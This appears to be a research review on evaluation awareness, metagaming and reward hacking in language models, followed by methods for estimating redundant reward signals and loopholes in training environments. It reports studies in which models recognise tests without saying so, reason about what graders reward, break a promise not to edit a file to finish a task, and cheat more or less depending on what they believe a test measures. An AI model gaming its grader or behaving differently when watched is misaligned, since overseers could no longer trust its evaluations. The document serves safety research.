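Developers often estimate evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a possible test in its reasoning. This count can fall while recognition improves. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by UK AISI of two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
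|---|---|---|
| Identifies an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Judged by the second row alone, the newer model would seem less aware of tests.

A model's activations might reveal that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so, but researchers can't check a method for detecting this unless they know when the recognition occurred. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a *model organism*, a model trained to have the property they wanted to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave both the symbol and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning, so that a § in the final answer marked recognition the model hadn't stated.

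When the system prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family, the model marked 99.7% of its answers with the symbol on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but 14.8% on ordinary user conversations. Adding to the prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on all the datasets where the researchers tried this. So the model's use of the symbol depends on both the format of the question and what the model is told about its situation.

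The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen marked answer above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four datasets, the best linear probe reached a median of 0.66. A method that translates activations into words reached 0.72, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. Even the best methods were close to chance on at least one dataset. On another, some scores were misleadingly high because the first word of the prompt was almost enough to predict the symbol.

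Developers can't yet rely on these methods to tell whether an intervention has removed recognition or only the mention of it. But the model organism is an imperfect stand-in for a model that recognises safety tests. Its symbol tracked the exam-like cues that the original model had often mentioned, but was slightly less common with remarks about the intent behind a request. When the prompt didn't say that the model was being evaluated, it marked only 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

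UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can adapt its behaviour to oversight without deciding whether it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that are not part of the task's scenario. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether it is being trained, tested or used.

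OpenAI studied a version of its model o3 during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming also rose in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

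The incentives mattered too. In one task, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation more and more over training. This increase did not occur when a low score would block deployment instead.

Later alignment training had very different effects on three of the tasks:

| Task | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
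|---|---|---|
| Admit that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Answer honestly when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Record values truthfully under pressure to falsify them | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model learned to act well for the right reasons or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. When metagaming leads to a wrong answer in alignment training, the training may change the model's guess about what the grader wants more easily than its reason for behaving well. This is another case of the equivalence problem, because both changes earn the reward.

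*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes experiments on o3 in which what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the company wanted. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the model on documents that gave them opposite beliefs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”*. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise not to edit a file. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

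Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Counting only what models wrote down, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT traffic.

### How often models suspect a test, and whether it matters

Reports from late 2026 on Anthropic's Claude models give much higher rates in safety tests, but the rates depend on what the testers counted:

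| Model | What testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, version before release | Considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI) | 96% of cases |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that treating the situation as a test shaped a choice (Anthropic) | 43% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 32% |

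For Anthropic's figures, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted scores of 6 or more. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

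Evidence about the effect is mixed. In a 2025 talk, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert misbehaviour and that adding it had the opposite effect. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. For such models, mentioning a test may be little more than a comment. (The edits change only what the model has written, so they could leave unspoken recognition intact.)

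*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect from models that behave well only when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its success rose substantially when it was told the correct purpose of the evaluation and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one.

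A small experiment with newer models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals both that the task is a test and what the test measures, so it isn't clear which Fable 5.2 responded to. The result covers only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

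If a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test matter more than its belief that it is being tested, hiding the test solves only part of the problem. Developers would also need to know what the model expects the grader to reward, and whether it still behaves well when that expectation is wrong.

### Describing the evaluator instead of hiding it

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model how good its evaluator is. During training, developers label each prompt with a description of the feedback, for example that the evaluator has a certain bias or is easily swayed. The model can then learn how the rewarded behaviour changes with the evaluator. After training, developers use a label describing a stricter or fairer evaluator than any in training, and rely on the model to extend the pattern to that evaluator.

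In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labeled by viewpoint. They then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training, and another model judged whether the answers treated opposing sides equally. It rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The result with shuffled labels shows that the gain came from the labels' content and not from the extra text. The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method undid slightly less than half of the damage from the biased data.

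The second experiment is closer to the problem of equal rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, correcting them earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, a measure of how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If its values were spread evenly, agreeing earned 1 on average, the same as correcting the user, so the rewards didn't favor honesty in a model trained without labels showing s. With those labels, a model earned more by correcting the user whenever s was below 1.

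The researchers then tested the models with a label for an evaluator that could not be swayed at all, a level they had left out of training:

| Training | Accepts wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct labels combine six training runs that learned to follow the labels closely with three that stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

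Evaluation-conditioned training doesn't exclude the strategy of behaving well only when tested. It makes the model's behaviour depend explicitly on a description of the evaluator, and then describes one that rewards good behaviour. The arithmetic model went back to accepting more wrong answers when the label described a more lenient evaluator. The labels must also be accurate during training, so developers need to know how their feedback goes wrong.

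Neither experiment involved a model that could tell tests from real use. In real use, the label describes an evaluator who usually isn't there, and a model that recognises this from other cues might ignore the label. Researchers could test this by training a model with accurate labels, then giving it a strict label together with strong signs that nobody is checking its work.

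## How could the number of redundant signals in a real training environment be estimated?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew the number of unwanted cues because they had planted them. Nobody knows the number for a real preference dataset or coding environment, and any estimate depends on what developers count.

A signal should count only if it predicts the training target. Response length, for example, does not count if long and short responses are preferred equally often. The model also has to be able to detect the signal, so the number can rise when developers train a stronger model on the same data. Signals that measure nearly the same thing, such as word count and sentence count, should count as one.

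Under Alavi's additive rule, the total salience of the unwanted signals matters more than their number. Ten independent signals that are each right 56% of the time have a total salience of 2.4, and a majority vote among them is right about 65% of the time. A hundred independent signals that are each right 52% of the time predict the target about equally well, but their total salience is 8.0. Many weak signals can therefore outweigh an intended signal that a few stronger ones could not. All hundred would almost never mislead at once by chance, but training that searches for high-scoring responses might push many of them in the same direction.

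### Labelling features and checking for copies

In the simplest method, developers list features, label each response for every feature, fit a regression that predicts the target, and count the features that improve the prediction. Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to predict raters' choices. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) instead predicted a reward model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo labeled a public preference dataset for 19 features, of which only helpfulness and harmlessness were intended. Predicting a model's scores reveals the signals that the model already uses, so it can miss dormant ones.

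Revel and colleagues calculated how well the other features together predict each feature, and dropped a feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. This keeps copies from inflating the count, although features that are copies in one dataset can differ in new data.

Researchers can also use correlations to estimate how many distinct features a list contains. The reward model ArmoRM produces 19 labelled scores, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A 2026 analysis compared these scores on 1,600 responses from a public preference dataset. The average absolute correlation between two scores was 0.454, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943. The 19 scores fell into about five groups.

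The *participation ratio* turns such correlations into one number:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which describe how the total variation divides among uncorrelated directions. The ratio is 19 for 19 uncorrelated scores and 1 for 19 copies. If all n scores have the same correlation ρ with one another, it simplifies to

PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

With n = 19 and ρ = 0.454, this gives 4.0. ArmoRM's correlations vary from pair to pair, which can only lower the ratio, so its scores have at most about four effective dimensions.

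This counts distinct scores, whether or not they predict the target. On the same dataset, only one of the 19 scores, readability, ranked the preferred response higher in at least 65% of pairs. On a benchmark whose pairs each test a particular ability, 17 of the 19 did. A score can also predict the target in reverse. The complexity score ranked the preferred response higher in only 38% of pairs on the first dataset, which makes it as informative as a score that is right 62% of the time.

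The ratio can also treat independent signals as copies. Two signals that are each right 95% of the time have a correlation of 0.81 even if their errors are independent, because both follow the target. Ten such signals have a participation ratio of only 1.4. Developers can avoid this by calculating the correlations separately for approved and rejected responses. Within each group the target is constant, so the correlations that remain come from shared errors. (The correction would probably make little difference to ArmoRM's scores on the first dataset, since most of them barely predicted the raters' choices.)

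Conversely, the ratio gives little weight to small differences. Two scores with a correlation of 0.943 count as 1.06 dimensions, but a model could still learn to exploit the cases where they differ.

### Discovering features automatically

A list written in advance omits anything its writers did not think of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, therefore extracted features from the data. They converted the two responses in each pair into vectors, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model then described each of the 32 resulting features in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers tested whether each feature predicted the raters' choices after controlling for length.

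Across five datasets, 47 features did so, or about nine per dataset. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. If these were all the signals, removing them one at a time would be feasible.

However, the features found by Movva and colleagues captured only 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest must come from features that the method missed or from combinations of features that a simple regression cannot use. By the arithmetic above, many weak signals can have a large total salience even if they account for only a small remaining share of the predictive power.

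The count also depends on how the method is set up. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features because larger autoencoders produced more redundant ones and were only slightly better at predicting which response was chosen. They tested each feature separately, so two copies of the same feature could both be counted. The method compares the two responses in a pair, so it cannot find a signal that both share, such as a sign in the prompt that the model is being tested.

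The count also depends on the tool used. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), one type of autoencoder produced more than four times as many interpretable features as principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also uses principal components for comparison, but directly checks whether the dimensions it finds are roughly independent and how much of the variation they explain.

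Researchers can measure these errors by creating data with known features and counting how many a method finds. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) generated 200 job-application letters with 16 relevant attributes, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. A strong language model that read all the letters listed 21 features, but these covered only 13 of the attributes. Several models that each read some of the letters together listed 23 features, which covered 12 of the attributes.

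Their own method found all 16 planted attributes. A language model compared letters two at a time and described how they differed, and a statistical model combined the comparisons into scores. The method initially produced 32 features, twice the true number. Dropping those with unreliable scores left 21, of which 16 each tracked a single planted attribute. Every method listed more features than there were attributes, even when it missed some attributes, so a simple count would have been about 30% to 100% too high.

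Scoring affects the count as well. Arnaudo and colleagues applied the method to online debates and calculated participation ratios for sets of 16 features, corrected for noise:

| Features | How a language model scored them | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered from the debates | By comparing two exchanges | About 8 |
| Discovered from the debates | One exchange at a time | 6 to 7 |
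| Proposed without seeing the debates | Either way | About 4 |

A low participation ratio can therefore mean that the scorer does not distinguish well between different features. This may also explain some of the correlation among ArmoRM's 19 scores, since a single model produces them all.

### Removing signals until prediction fails

Developers could instead train a classifier to predict the target from a model's activations, delete what the classifier used, and train another. The number of rounds before prediction fails would be an estimate of the number of redundant signals. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this procedure, called *iterative nullspace projection*, to remove gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. In each round, a linear classifier finds a direction that separates male-associated from female-associated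 words, and the procedure deletes that direction from every vector. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender information spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

However, the number of rounds can exceed the number of separate signals. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, achieved with one deletion what took the original procedure 10 to 15 rounds. They deleted the direction that runs from the average female-associated vector to the average male-associated one. The original procedure instead deletes the classifier's direction, which depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the groups. If that direction is 45 degrees away from the line between the averages, deleting it leaves 71% of the gap between them. After ten such rounds,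 3% of the gap remains, so ten rounds can correspond to a single difference.

This method can also count several signals as one. Suppose four independent signals predict approval, and each has its own direction in the activations. A good linear classifier combines all four into a single direction. If the signals vary in the same way among approved and rejected responses, deleting that direction can leave linear classifiers unable to predict approval after one round.

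Even when the type of classifier that developers use can no longer make the prediction, another type may still succeed. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still identify gender 85% of the time. Randomising named signals in the data, as Alavi does, avoids confusing signals with directions, but developers have to find each signal first.

Researchers can check for redundant features inside a network by disabling them separately and together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, did this in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in individual cells. Disabling two features related to the same biological process had about 74% of the effect expected from adding their separate effects, and for three features the figure was 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, since the effects overlap. But if either of two copies were enough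 for the network, disabling one would have no effect and disabling both would have a large one, so the combined effect would exceed the sum. Either result is a reason not to count the two features separately. Because the test measures redundancy in the network's representations, it can only correct a count of signals obtained another way.

### Training predictors that have to differ

A network trained in the ordinary way may use only one of several signals. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for the others by training several models at once. All the models have to predict the labels, but training penalises any two of them for responding to the same changes in the input. The penalty is

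cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

where ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x) describe how each model's output changes as the input x changes. It is zero when the two directions of greatest change are at right angles. A further penalty discourages the models from relying on changes that do not occur in natural images, because otherwise each could pick its own few pixels.

Teney and colleagues tested this on images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. An ordinary network used only the picture of a handwritten digit and was right about half the time when only one of the other pictures predicted the label. When they trained eight models together and then fine-tuned them, the best model for each picture came close to the highest accuracy achievable from that picture alone, so the method can reveal signals that an ordinary network leaves unused.

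The method is less useful for counting redundant signals. Training any number of models from 4 to 24 gave excellent results, because the additional models learned to use smaller parts of the pictures. The method broke down above 24, the researchers' estimate of the number of dimensions in which the images vary. Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of models that fit the labels could indicate the degree of underspecification, but they leave testing this to future work. In this experiment, that number could have been 24, six times the number of planted signals.

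*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to fit the training labels, and the heads' predictions have to be statistically independent on unlabelled data, where the signals may not all predict the same label. Disagreement would not be enough, because two heads that always give opposite answers use the same feature.

Lee and colleagues choose how many heads to train, usually two, so the number of heads is not an estimate of the number of signals. When they trained 20 heads to classify points in a plane, they got 20 different dividing lines from only two signals, the points' coordinates, because each head weighted the coordinates differently.

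Research on gene activity has measured a case in which many rules fit the same data about equally well. In 2005, Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed the data behind a list of 70 genes used to predict breast cancer outcomes. They found that the same data could have produced many other lists that predicted outcomes about as well. Many genes were related to survival to a similar degree, and their ranking changed with the patients in the sample.

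Statnikov and colleagues (2013) developed algorithms to find all the *Markov boundaries* in such data, which are the smallest sets of variables that contain all the information in the data about the target. There can be far more of these sets than signals. For example, five independent signals with four interchangeable copies each would give 4⁵ = 1,024 sets of five variables. Developers could therefore estimate the number of signals better from the size of a set than from the number of sets. Genes that take part in the same process tend to be active together, so many of the lists for breast cancer may contain copies of the same few signals.

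### Measuring overlap with information theory

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the target. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed how to split the information from two signals, X₁ and X₂, into four parts. R is redundant information, which either signal provides. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one signal, and J is joint information, available only from both together:

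I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + J

The data determine the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknown parts, so the method needs a separate definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer take the smaller amount of information that either signal gives about each outcome and average it over the outcomes. The table applies this to two cues that are each right 70% of the time:

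| Information in bits | Independent errors | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| One cue alone | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Both cues | 0.219 | 0.119 |
| Redundant part | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Unique to either cue | 0 | 0 |
| Joint part | 0.100 | 0 |

The redundant part is the same in both columns, even though only the copies are redundant in the ordinary sense, because the definition compares how much information the cues provide, not whether it is the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticises the definition, proposes another, and notes that researchers do not agree on how to measure redundancy. The difference R − J separates the two cases here, at 0.019 bits for the independent cues and 0.119 bits for the copies. But as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, redundant and joint information can both be present, so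 a difference near zero does not show that both are absent.

The number of parts also grows very quickly with the number of signals. There are 18 parts with three signals, according to *Multivariate information measures* (2011), and more than 7,500 with five. Developers with dozens of signals could not estimate every part.

They can instead treat the unwanted signals as one group and the intended signals as another. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) proposes measuring spuriousness as the unique information that the unwanted group has about the target. This quantity is zero exactly when adding noise to the intended signals could reproduce the unwanted group's relation to the target.

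In the earlier example, the intended signal was right 95% of the time and competed with independent cues that were each right 70% of the time. A single cue has no unique information by this measure, because adding errors to the intended signal can produce a signal that is right 70% of the time. Three cues together also have none, because the odds that they are right when they all agree are 12.7 to 1, lower than the intended signal's 19 to 1. When four cues agree, the odds are 29.6 to 1, which no noisy version of the intended signal could match, so the measure becomes positive.

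Alavi's rule sets the same limit of three uncovered cues. The two limits agree because both depend on whether the unwanted cues together can provide stronger evidence than the intended signal. This assumes one intended signal that has two values and is equally reliable for both outcomes. So in principle, developers could tell whether they have covered enough cues without counting them. They would still need to know which signals are intended, and information is hard to estimate reliably for text, whose features are numerous and varied.

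### Estimating the loopholes that nobody has found

For coding environments, developers want to know how many loopholes remain after a search. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and checking how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same calculation, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ items, and m items appear in both, the estimated total is

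N = n₁n₂ / m.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the loopholes in a training environment, so using the method here is a proposal. Suppose one team finds 12 loopholes and another finds 10, with six in common. The estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that every loophole is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose an environment has ten obvious loopholes and 40 obscure ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given obvious one and a 5% chance of finding any given obscure one. On average, each team finds 11, and about eight appear on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of about 15 loopholes, although there are 50. Lists from two copies of the same language model would overlap even more, because the copies tend to search in the same places. Developers should therefore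 use very different searchers, such as human testers and models trained on the environment, and treat the result as a lower bound.

Planting loopholes deliberately gives another estimate. If testers find 13 of 16 planted loopholes and 26 real ones, the estimated total number of real loopholes is 26 × 16/13 = 32. This works only if the planted loopholes are about as hard to find as the real ones.

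Developers can also search for loopholes by training models repeatedly. Suppose they train 40 models from different random starting points. Three models each adopt a loophole that no other model adopts, and the rest adopt loopholes that several models share. The chance that the next run adopts a new loophole is roughly 3/40, or 7.5%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to predict how often unseen species will turn up. Developers may care more about this chance than about how many loopholes exist. The estimate applies only while the common loopholes stay open. Once developers close them, models may adopt loopholes that training had not previously led them to explore.

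### A protocol for one environment

For a preference dataset, developers could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down the target and the intended signal, then collect ratings of responses from the model they are about to train.
2. Search for features with two unrelated methods, such as comparisons by a language model and a sparse autoencoder. Include features of the prompt and the session as well as the response.
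3. Plant some known signals in a copy of the data and record what share of them each method finds.
4. Test which features predict the target, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* does by comparing preferred and rejected responses, and repeat the test on data not used in the search.
5. Calculate correlations separately for preferred and rejected responses. Count features that always occur together as one signal, but keep all of them on the list in case they separate later.
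6. Use the share of planted signals found, and the overlap between the two methods, to estimate how many signals are missing.
7. Edit one signal at a time and measure how much the trained model's score changes, which gives an estimate of total salience.
8. Collect ratings for pairs that are equal in the intended signal and in every listed feature, and train the strongest available model to predict them.

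If the last model does better than guessing, the list is incomplete. Its accuracy does not show how many signals are missing, since 65% accuracy could come from ten signals or a hundred. For a coding environment, the second step would be a search for loopholes instead of features.

Some signals may be hard to list because nobody has a name for them. Kendiukhov found that eight of the 20 features with the most connections in Geneformer had no known biological label, so a search limited to labelled features would have missed them. Developers can also name a signal without finding all of it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a preference model that gave lower scores to answers containing web addresses. Disabling five features that responded to parts of the addresses did not close the gap in scores.

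A stronger model may also detect signals that the model in the last step cannot. In the experiments by Singh and Chaudhary, larger models more often recognised a test from its purpose, which is difficult to reduce to a single feature. Developers could repeat the last step with increasingly large models. If each larger model predicts the ratings better than the one before, the count will probably be too low for the next model as well.

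The signals vary with the data. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely to be preferred in another dataset. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the model does. In the coding benchmark with one loophole, a sample of 1,000 responses would have contained about one hack before training, but most responses were hacks by the end. Developers would therefore have to repeat the count on new responses during training.
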